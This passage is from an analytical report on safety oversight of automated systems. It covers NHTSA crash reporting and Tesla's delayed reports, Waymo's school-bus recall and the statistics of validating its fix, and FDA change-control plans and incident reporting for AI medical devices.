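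These reports made a large difference to EA22002. Of its 467 relevant crashes, 421 appeared in reports under the order or in the media, but only 12 in owners' complaints to NHTSA and 10 in the older early-warning system. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains that manufacturers file early-warning reports only quarterly and that the reports don't identify cars with automated systems.

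The order still can't reveal a crash that nobody has told the manufacturer about. It also leaves out many minor crashes, and a change that took effect on 16 June 2025 excluded more of them.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Airbag deployment only | Report within five days | Unchanged |
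| Level 2 car; a vehicle towed away, none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Nothing to report that month | Report saying so | No report |
| Several companies know of the same crash | Each reports | One report is usually enough |

NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because it forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often took several days to begin. That seems reasonable, since four extra days matter little when a repair takes months. The loss of tow-away reports is more serious for systems like Autopilot. If nobody goes to hospital and the crash involves no pedestrian or cyclist, Tesla now has to report it only if an airbag deploys, and airbag deployment is also among the main triggers for Tesla's own telemetry. The order and the telemetry therefore miss many of the same crashes.

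The order doesn't require companies to report mileage. By August 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,308 of more than 2,600 reported Level 2 crashes, though NHTSA notes that Tesla also has the most Level 2 cars on American roads (heise online, *US authority investigates*). The senators want NHTSA to require reports of mileage and of dangerous events that don't end in a crash. NHTSA is seeking to extend the reporting programme by three years in its narrower form.

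### The reports that came months late

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit, AQ25002, of Tesla's crash reporting (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). The agency found that Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, many of them in a single batch. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. Tesla told the agency that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem. The company did not immediately respond to a press request for comment (Carrier Management, 2025).

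A late report breaks the rules only if the company already had notice of the crash. In its September 2025 *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, NHTSA listed more than 120 reports and asked Tesla when it first learned of each crash. The agency had also received allegations that Tesla left some crashes unreported after customers raised them in complaints or warranty claims, and it asked for a list of any such crashes.

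In its revised *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), dated 10 October, NHTSA asks about outages in Tesla's databases and faulty communication modules in the cars. According to the request, Tesla had recognised that some data sources were failing to identify crashes as intended, and had begun searching older data for crashes it should have reported. NHTSA also asks what Tesla does when a customer or lawsuit alleges a crash that its telemetry doesn't confirm. If staff treat missing telemetry as evidence that nothing happened, Tesla's reports will omit crashes that the telemetry missed.

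Tesla replied in November 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answers permanently confidential, arguing that publishing them would show competitors how it finds and investigates incidents. NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision on the request.

A separate investigation covers FSD in glare, fog and other poor visibility. An FSD crash killed someone on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras' view is impaired, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that earlier attention to the crash would have brought an earlier repair.

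Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. When NHTSA escalated the investigation in March 2026, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

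## Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, owns all the cars in this recall, so it can monitor the whole fleet and update it within days. It avoids most of Tesla's problems with missing crash data and owners who reverse a setting. In autumn 2025 its taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo caught an early case through its monitoring, found a cause, and had new software on every affected car within eight weeks, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses.

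### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written at Waymo, describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to review each new software release. Under the criterion for verification and validation, engineers write requirements and attach tests to each one. They also monitor cars in service to decide when to change a requirement or add a new one. The standard diagrams of the V-model leave out this path from operation back to the top of the V.

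Another criterion, impeded progress, sets target rates for improper stops and for delays to other vehicles. For a separate criterion on the rules of the road, engineers turn traffic laws into testable requirements and set targets, such as a success rate per encounter, for the most important ones. These two criteria can conflict. A car waiting for a school bus is obeying the law but may be holding up traffic, and a change meant to reduce delays could make it drive on too soon.

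Staff who run the Field Safety programme look for new sources of harm in daily operation and can suspend all or part of the service. Any risk that stays above "very low" after mitigation becomes an escalated issue with a deadline. A Safety Board of senior managers gives final approval to each release and decides how gradually to install it and how many miles the fleet may drive with it.

Favarò and colleagues publish none of the targets, so outsiders can't tell how often vehicles would have had to pass school buses to block a release. They write that single events have blocked or restricted deployments, but no criterion automatically outweighs the others.

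### From the August release to the recall

Most of the dates below come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which Waymo notified NHTSA of the defect.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the software release that contained the fault |
| Mid-September | Waymo has installed the release widely |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
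| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers investigate a rising rate of passed buses, find the fault and write a fix |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an evaluation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue the fix as a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs it on all 3,067 affected cars |
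| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

The feedback loop worked well at the start of this sequence. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the event of 22 September, although nobody had been hurt and the police had not issued a citation. The engineers then noticed that such events were becoming more common, so Waymo was tracking something close to a safety performance indicator. Waymo decided on a hotfix 38 days after the first known event and finished installing it 18 days later. That is quick for an industry in which revising a hazard analysis alone can take weeks to months.

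However, all 12 citations fall within those eight weeks. In the filing, Waymo does not mention any interim limit on driving near school buses, so children had only the old software to protect them until the update.

NHTSA learned of the problem from the media. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless car in Atlanta that came out of a side street on 22 September and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off. This may be the event listed for the same date in Waymo's chronology, though Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph. The Standing General Order covers crashes, so it did not require Waymo to report passing a stopped school bus. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

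On 24 November, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo on NHTSA's behalf in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking whether it had fixed the fault and would file a recall. The Safety Board made its decision eight days later, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses. Michigan Public (2025) quoted Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, as saying that "holding the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior should be better".

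Every car had received the update by 17 November, before Waymo filed the recall, so the recall led to no further changes in the cars. Recalls are usually measured by the share of vehicles repaired, and by that measure this one was complete on the day it was filed. The filing does not include the rate of violations before or after the update.

### An old feature and a new prediction method

Waymo counts public buses and school buses as priority vehicles, and its software includes features that keep its cars from blocking such vehicles. If a taxi is in a bus's way, the software can move the taxi. These features had been in the cars for some time without causing this problem.

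The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new method, the software sometimes calculated that a taxi waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved the taxi out of the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the older feature moves the taxi whenever the estimated chance that the bus wants to pull away exceeds 50%. For a typical loading bus, the old prediction method estimates 30% and the new one estimates 60%. The new method could still be more accurate for traffic as a whole and pass every prediction test. The older feature would also pass its own tests, because nobody had changed its code. The regression appears only when the two run together, so the engineers had to test the combination at a stopped school bus to find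 it.

Waymo could have replayed recorded school-bus encounters through both releases and counted the negative flips, the encounters where the old release waited and the new one drove on. Its filing doesn't describe how it tested the August release. Any road tests in the weeks before 20 August would have fallen largely in the school holidays, when few school buses run, which may have made the fault harder to find.

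After the repair, the software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. This is a sensible revision because engineers can write such a rule down and check it, though the rule still depends on the car recognising the signals.

Waymo does not say in the filing whether the new prediction method was learned from data. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman speculates that a move to end-to-end machine learning caused the problem. He expects such a system to handle ordinary driving better but to be hard to correct in unusual cases. The public evidence doesn't show whether he is right about the cause. The same regression could occur with two hand-written components, though a learned predictor would make it harder to foresee by reading the change.

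### The 19 violations in Austin

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses that film cars passing an extended stop arm. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo car. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district found the violations when the Atlanta incident prompted it to review its video. The best record of the hazard outside Waymo therefore came from cameras Austin had installed to catch human drivers.

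Austin ISD's lawyers wrote to Waymo on 20 November 2025. The district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after a 5 November letter in which, by the district's account, Waymo gave assurances that software updates were in place to resolve the issue.

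Some or all of the cars in these five incidents may still have had the old software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that all 19 violations took place between 19 August and 14 November, and Waymo didn't finish installing the hotfix until 17 November. Some reports make the five look like failures of the finished repair. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), for example, gives 17 November as the date of the update, then mentions five more incidents after Waymo said it had updated the software.

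The district complained that the updates weren't working as intended or as quickly as required. The dates support the complaint about speed better than the complaint about function. Still, if Waymo told the district that the updates were in place on the day it began installing them, its assurance was premature.

Clearer evidence against the repair came on 1 December, when another car illegally passed a school bus in Austin two weeks after the rollout ended. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reported that the district concluded the changes had not resolved the problem. Waymo's Safety Board met on 2 December. The recall filing does not mention this violation. Waymo may have attributed it to another cause or may not have finished investigating it.

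The early violations are also hard to reconcile with the filing. FOX 7 Austin reports that Austin's violations began in the first week of classes in August, about a month before Waymo had installed the faulty release widely. Waymo installs software in stages, so a few cars may have received the release early. If so, Waymo missed those violations, because its first known event is on 22 September. If not, something older than the release was also making the cars pass school buses.

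The citation count also suggests more than one cause. Waymo links only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations are missing from its list. Some of those may not have led to citations by then, but others may have had different causes.

Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). A violation before the August release would point to an older fault, but the total doesn't show whether any of the nine happened that early.

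Descriptions of the incidents support the same conclusion. Waymo's filing covers cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on. But the district's head of transport said that some cars didn't stop at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Koopman watched the videos and found many in which the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. A rule that keeps a waiting car from driving on can't prevent those cases. The November update also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which may have addressed this, but the filing doesn't describe them.

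### How many clean encounters a repair needs

Suppose Waymo wants to show that its repaired cars pass fewer than 1 in 10,000 stopped school buses. If the true chance of a violation is *p* in each encounter, and encounters are independent, the chance of *n* encounters without a violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Engineers can rule out a given value of *p*, with 95% confidence, if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

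n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the true rate is probably below 3/*n* after *n* encounters with no violations. A hundred clean encounters show only that the rate is probably below about 3%. To show that it is probably below 1 in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 clean encounters, as in the example of the taxis and pedestrians, and more if any violation occurred.

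| Violations seen | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

The test can also fail a repair that meets the target. A fleet with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would complete 30,000 encounters without a violation only 22% of the time. A fleet with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would do so 74% of the time. A company that wants to pass on its first attempt therefore needs software far better than the target, or a longer trial that allows a few violations.

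How long this takes depends on how often the cars meet school buses. Koopman puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 200 cars. If each met two stopped school buses per school day (an invented figure), the fleet would have 2,000 encounters a week and would need 15 weeks of term to reach 30,000. The 1.5 violations a week before the repair would then be a rate of 7.5 per 10,000 encounters. Showing only that the repaired cars were better than that would take 4,000 encounters without a violation, or two weeks. The repaired cars actually went no more than two weeks without a violation, until the one on 1 December.

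Waymo had six days between the committee's decision on 30 October and the first installations. Waymo reports "successful validation" in the filing but gives no details. Six days of driving in Austin could not have supplied 30,000 encounters at the invented rate, so the evidence for such a low rate would have had to come mainly from simulation or recorded drives.

Simulation can produce 30,000 encounters overnight, but the 3/*n* limit then applies only to simulated buses. If engineers generated all 30,000 by varying a dozen recorded incidents, the encounters also wouldn't be independent. They could show convincingly that the repair works for the fault the engineers had found, yet provide no evidence about a car that fails to recognise the bus.

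A fault like this justifies installing a promising repair before the proof is complete, because the old software is known to be worse. But the hazard stays open in the log, and the count restarts from zero with the new version. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which would measure exposure. It also asked which software version was involved in each incident, in enough detail to distinguish one update from the next. With both answers, NHTSA could calculate separate incident rates for the old and new software.

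### The test day and the remote agent's mistake

In December, Waymo and the Austin school district spent four hours collecting data together in a car park. The district supplied seven school buses from different manufacturers and Waymo brought two cars, according to an article in the records of the Oregon Legislature. A district official said that Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations afterwards.

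In a statement that Koopman quotes, Waymo said the purpose was to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data can help developers train a detector or find out which lights it misreads, but they can't show that violations have become rare. Even if the cars had made 240 passes in the four hours, one a minute, without a violation, the true violation rate could still have been more than 1%. Repeated passes of the same seven buses in a car park are also a poor sample of driving on Austin's streets. The interest in light patterns suggests that Waymo was by then looking at how its cars recognise active signals, which is a different problem from the one in the recall filing.

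On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin, this time partly because of human error. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car, coming the other way with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

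The car's software sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth human driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

Waymo's cars also pass stopped buses for reasons that the November repair would not fix. In one case, the car stopped correctly and waited, then moved because a human agent had given it wrong information, rather than to clear the way for another vehicle as in the recall filing. The priority rule could not help because the agent's answer meant, in effect, that there were no active signals to obey.

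A hazard log should hold both failures under one hazard, passing a stopped school bus, with a separate cause and mitigation for each. MIL-STD-882E would rank better training for agents as a weak mitigation. Waymo could instead design the software to keep the car still while its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent answers, or require two agents to agree. Either change would cause more needless waiting, and Waymo would have to accept a worse score for impeded progress.

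| What the car did | Source | Would the new priority rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| Waited or slowed, then moved to avoid blocking another vehicle | Waymo's recall filing | Yes |
| Never stopped or slowed | School Transportation News; Koopman | No |
| Waited, then moved on a remote agent's wrong answer | NTSB | No |
| Passed a bus before Waymo had installed the August release widely | FOX 7 Austin | Unknown |

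Favarò and colleagues include remote assistance among the operations Waymo's safety analysis covers, so the hazard was within the company's framework. NHTSA had also asked Waymo on 3 December to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident. It is also investigating similar incidents in Austin and intends to issue safety recommendations.

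### Recall query RQ26006

NHTSA closed its evaluation in November 2026 and replaced it with a recall query, RQ26006, the same kind of review it had opened into Tesla's Autopilot recall. The query dates from 6 November and covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA says it has identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the remedy. It is asking whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

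The number of incidents after the repair does not by itself show that the repair failed or made things worse, because the period after it is much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. Nearly a year passed between then and the query, or about 35 weeks of school excluding holidays. If the weekly rate had not changed, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the repair.

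| Share of incidents after the repair | Weekly rate after, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 51% | Down by almost three-quarters |
| 80% | About the same |
| 90% | More than twice as high |

All three shares are majorities. The calculation assumes that the earlier incidents all fell within those nine weeks, but NHTSA had asked Waymo for records going back three years. It also ignores that NHTSA and the school districts, once they were investigating, probably found incidents they would previously have missed, which would make the later period look worse. The number of affected cars changed little, from 3,067 to 2,895, but NHTSA doesn't give their mileage or how often they encountered school buses. The agency treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

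Austin's violation counts are public but too small to show whether the repair worked. The district had counted 19 violations by 14 November 2025 and 24 by mid-January. Allowing for about three weeks of holidays, the rate was roughly one a week after the repair, compared with 1.5 before. A drop that large would occur by chance more than one time in five even if the repair had done nothing. The Claims Journal report on the new query still gives Austin's total as 19, although none of those 19 came after the remedy date.

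Waymo's strongest evidence is more recent. The company says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). There were about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and the query. The rule of three works for weeks as well as encounters, so with no citations in 20 weeks, the true rate is probably below 3/20, or 0.15 a week, a tenth of Austin's rate in autumn 2025.

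That is good evidence of improvement if the districts kept checking their video and issuing citations as before. It covers only places where somebody films the buses, and NHTSA may be counting incidents that never led to a citation. It is also weak evidence that the November repair worked. If violations continued through the winter and stopped in the spring, a later change by Waymo is the likely reason. The recall describes only the November update, so the public record of the defect would then lack the revision that worked.

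A large drop in the incident rate would not by itself make the remedy adequate. The repair was incomplete if some of the later incidents had the same cause as the original ones, and Waymo made the recall too narrow if they had other causes. NHTSA needs to examine each incident to determine its cause, and could then ask Waymo for a wider recall.

### Whether to stop driving near school buses

In its November letter, the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Koopman quotes the district's police chief as saying the company "did not agree with our risk assessment". The district repeated the request in January.

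Waymo defended itself mainly with its overall safety record. It told CBS News that its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). According to Axios, it also said in December that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. In the recall filing, Waymo added that no collisions had occurred and that the cars' sensors could still detect people while passing a bus.

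The overall record matters because people who can't get a Waymo may travel in a car with a human driver, and human drivers also pass school buses. Austin has issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles for doing so. A complete pause during the district's hours would have taken the taxis off the road for more than eight hours a day, so it isn't obvious that it would have made children safer.

But a low average crash rate can hide a high risk in one situation, as averages did for the retrained driving models. Even 24 passes without a collision are weak evidence of safety, since the risk could still be as high as about 12% per pass. A stopped bus can also block the view of a child until the child steps out, when even a car with good sensors may have too little time to brake.

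Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, so a good average does not excuse a clear failure. He thinks that until Waymo had solved the problem, it should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. It could have avoided known bus stops at the scheduled times, used the district's bus-tracking app or put safety drivers in the cars. These measures would cost much less than a complete pause, and Waymo's own Field Safety criterion allows partial suspension. This is the most persuasive part of his case, because such limits would have protected children whatever the cause of the failures, including causes that Waymo had not yet found.

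Some of his other criticisms are weaker. His estimate that Waymo is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers around school buses does not account for how many buses each car meets. He compares 24 violations among 200 Waymo cars, or 12%, with about 1% of Austin's human drivers, but a taxi that works all day meets many more school buses than a private car. If it met twelve times as many, the two would have the same rate per encounter. Waymo would also need the rate per encounter to support its claim to be better than human drivers, and it does not appear to have published it.

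Koopman also counts two failed repairs, the November update and the December recall. The filing shows that these were the same software, so he has probably counted one repair twice. He writes that Waymo reacted only under public pressure, whereas Waymo says it first detected the problem on 22 September. Waymo says only that the engineering work took place "in October", so it may have begun before or after NHTSA intervened.

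In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks whether the behaviour behind the violations was old or new, which matters for Waymo's safety case. If it was old, Waymo had either missed it or failed to act on it. If it was new, Waymo had missed it when validating the August release, and millions of safe miles on earlier software had not shown how the new software would behave around school buses. Waymo's filing supports the view that the fault it describes was new, but the August violations leave open the possibility that some of the behaviour was old.

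He also reports a comparison with human drivers that doesn't depend on the number of encounters. About 98% of the people who received a violation in Austin's first semester did not receive a second. A fine gives a human driver a reason to be more careful. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a citation for one car doesn't change how the fleet drives until engineers find the cause and update every car.

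### The freeway recall

Waymo has since handled another hazard in the order that Koopman recommends. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Waymo was recalling 4,488 robotaxis because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Waymo had no final repair yet, so it was keeping the cars off freeways.

This restriction keeps the cars off freeways, which removes the hazard whatever its cause, so Waymo doesn't need 30,000 encounters without a failure to show that the cars won't enter closed freeway lanes while it lasts. Freeways are easier to avoid than school buses because they are fixed on a map, while a bus may stop on almost any street. Once the cars return to freeways, Waymo will again need many encounters to show that the repair works. Closed lanes are probably much rarer than stopped school buses,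 so a fleet would take longer to collect enough encounters, and Waymo may have to rely even more on simulated closures to decide when the repair is good enough.

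## Planned updates and incident reports for AI medical devices

Waymo repaired every affected car before filing its recall, but a company that sells diagnostic AI in the United States often can't fix its product before going to the regulator. It generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before releasing a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement applies to many products, since the FDA had authorised 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025, according to the PR Urgent press release *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026).

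A separate application for every retrained model would be slow, so the FDA also lets companies apply for changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which the agency reviews together with the device. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022 (Innolitics, *2024 FDA Guidance*, 2024). A company that follows its authorised plan needs no new application for the changes in it.

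### The three parts of a change plan

FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), calls for a description of the planned modifications, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 edition has the same three parts and explains each at length.

In the description of modifications, the company lists a few specific changes that it can test. These changes may improve measured performance, add compatible equipment, or adapt the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The company also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

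The **modification protocol** covers data, retraining, testing and release. The company has to keep test data away from its developers and set pass marks in advance. It should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. If it compared only with the previous version and allowed a two-point drop in sensitivity each time, five updates could all pass and together lower sensitivity by ten points.

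If a new version fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Allowing retests could tempt a company to keep testing until something passes, so the FDA also asks how the company will avoid overfitting to a test set it reuses.

In the **impact assessment**, the company weighs the benefits and risks, including unintended bias, of each change and then of all the changes together. It also considers how each change affects the others and the rest of the device, the kind of interaction that caused Waymo's school-bus fault.

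Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected bleeding on brain CT scans so that radiologists read those scans first. The software detects 94% of bleeds.

| Part of the plan | Entry for the bleeding detector |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Add CT scanners that meet a stated image standard; same update for all hospitals, at most twice a year |
| Protocol: data | Scans from several hospitals; three radiologists decide which show bleeding; developers can't see the test scans |
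| Protocol: retraining | Retrain when enough scans from a new scanner model are available |
| Protocol: testing | Sensitivity no more than two points below the original version's, on old and new scanners; no more false alarms |
| Protocol: release | Tell users, revise the labelling, track missed bleeds by scanner model |
| Impact assessment | Better results on new scanners could cost sensitivity on old ones, so test both |

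### Changes outside the plan

A change can fall outside a plan because the plan doesn't list it or because the company didn't follow the protocol. The FDA illustrates both with hypothetical devices.

| Device | Within its plan | Outside its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software | Runs on more phones that meet the camera standard | Uses a heat-sensing camera, or gives results directly to patients |
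| Feeding-tube checker for X-rays | Detects more misplaced tubes; works with more X-ray machines | Also looks for collapsed lungs |
| Intensive-care alarm | Gives fewer false alarms with similar sensitivity | Claims to predict instability before it begins |
| Ventilator adviser | Retrained for patients with a particular condition | Same retraining, but with a different standard for the correct answer |

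The scheme can be strict. In the ventilator example, the FDA had authorised the change, but the company could not get the reference data it had promised and so needed a new application. An authorised plan is binding, even though the guidance is not. If a company departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can have it seized.

Urgent repairs may also be poorly suited to these plans. The FDA has separate draft guidance for all medical devices, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*. A summary of it by The FDA Group, a consultancy, suggests that changes to address safety issues or recalls generally don't belong in a plan. But the AI guidance lists data drift as a possible trigger for retraining, so a company can plan for some kinds of deterioration if it foresees them.

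### How ISO 14971 returns field data to the risk file

A change plan sets out how to revise a device, but someone must first notice that it needs revising. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, covers this step and requires a *risk management file*, which serves much the same purpose as a hazard log.

Clause 10 of the 2019 edition requires the manufacturer to actively collect information during and after production from its factory, users, service staff, suppliers and public sources, including news of similar devices. The manufacturer must then review whether this information reveals an unrecognised hazard, or shows that a known risk is no longer acceptable or that the device's overall risk is no longer acceptable given its benefits. It must also consider whether the state of the art has changed.

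If field data matters for safety, the manufacturer reassesses the risks in its risk file, checks whether its existing controls still work, and considers what to do about devices already in use. This applies whether or not anyone was hurt, so an error that a doctor corrects in time can lead to a new risk rating even when no law requires an incident report.

### A hospital buys new scanners

Suppose one hospital replaces its CT scanners, and the new ones produce slightly different images. The bleeding detector's sensitivity there falls from 94% to 84%. The hospital scans 1,000 patients a month, of whom 50 have a bleed, so the software now misses eight bleeds a month instead of three. Radiologists still read every scan and find the bleeds, but they reach the missed ones later because the software hasn't moved those scans up the queue.

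*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes *covariate shift* as a change in the inputs that leaves their relationship to the disease unchanged. In *concept drift*, that relationship also changes.

The hospital has to compare the software's output with the radiologists' final reports, because counting alerts would not reveal the problem. If the software wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans, the monthly total falls from about 95 alerts to 90, while chance alone typically moves it by about ten. With a threshold of seven missed bleeds in a month, the hospital would notice the decline in about 71% of months. A detector that still worked normally would cross that threshold in about 3% of months.

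If the manufacturer pools data from 40 hospitals of this size, it could easily miss the fault, because it sees 125 missed bleeds in a month instead of the expected 120, which is well within normal variation. To find the fault, the manufacturer needs results for each hospital and scanner model, and the hospital has to tell it about the new scanners.

American law requires reports from manufacturers, importers and *user facilities*, such as hospitals. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. It normally has 30 days, or five working days if immediate action is needed to protect public health. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions.

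| What somebody finds | Required response |
|---|---|
| A radiologist promptly corrects one missed bleed | No report from the hospital; the manufacturer reports only if it judges the miss a dangerous malfunction |
| A late reading may have contributed to a serious injury | Hospital and manufacturer both report |
| Sensitivity has fallen by ten points, with no known injury | No obvious report type; the manufacturer reviews the risk file |

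The FDA authorised the software knowing that it would miss 6% of bleeds, so the manufacturer can't conclude from one miss that the software malfunctioned. Eight misses in a month probably do indicate a malfunction, but nobody can tell which three of them would have happened anyway.

The hospital can immediately stop relying on the software for the new scanners. Going back to an older version wouldn't help, because the scanners changed, not the software. The manufacturer may need to file a new application before releasing a retrained model.

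| Situation | Does the plan cover the retrained model? |
|---|---|
| The scanners meet the plan's image standard, and the model passes every test | Yes |
| The scanners produce a type of image the plan doesn't mention | No |
| One radiologist labels the test scans instead of the promised three | No |
| The manufacturer wants a special version for this hospital | No, because the plan promises the same update for all |

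In the last three situations, the manufacturer will probably need a new application.

Testing takes time even when the plan covers the repair. If the retrained model detects 47 of 50 new bleeds, or 94%, its true sensitivity could be from about 84% to 98%. If it detects 376 of 400, also 94%, the range narrows to about 91% to 96%, but this hospital would need eight months to collect 400 bleeds. The FDA also generally wants test data from several hospitals that did not supply the training data, so the manufacturer needs other customers with the same scanners.

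### What the FDA's incident database contains

The FDA collects incident reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a sample of 823 AI devices. Of these reports, 91% described malfunctions, 9% injuries and 0.2% deaths.

Most reports concern a few products. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes accounts for 319 reports and DarioHealth's blood-glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. According to the paper, fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but this is inconsistent with its table, where the four largest product categories account for 776 reports, or 82%. Either way, the database contains very little about most AI devices.

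A large number of reports doesn't show that a product is dangerous, because MAUDE doesn't record how much each product is used and some makers report more diligently than others. A product with few reports can still have serious failures, as with a remote patient-monitoring platform that had only two reports, both of which involved failing to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The reports are also poor evidence about causes. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor and were reported as not caused by the device. In another case, HeartFlow reported an injury after its heart analysis missed a patient's disease, then traced the error to a human analyst. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. An investigator who suspects that a new scanner is the cause needs both details.

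*MADE* (2026), which tests text-classification software on the FDA's reports, raises a further problem. Some labels come from manufacturers, who may have an interest in how they describe an event, and a single person appears to have labelled each report. Sorting the reports by machine would make them quicker to search but would not correct wrong labels.

### Why drift, bias and corrected errors go missing

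MAUDE records individual events, each involving a device and usually a patient. This works reasonably well for a broken pump, but Babic and colleagues point out that many AI failures appear only across a group of patients. A model that gives a healthy person an 80% chance of having a disease may still be right about the risk. If it gives 100 people an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, but no single patient's record shows it.

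The same problem applies to bias. A skin-cancer detector might work well on average but raise far more false alarms for one skin tone than for others. Each false alarm looks like an ordinary error until somebody compares the groups, and no standard event type covers that comparison.

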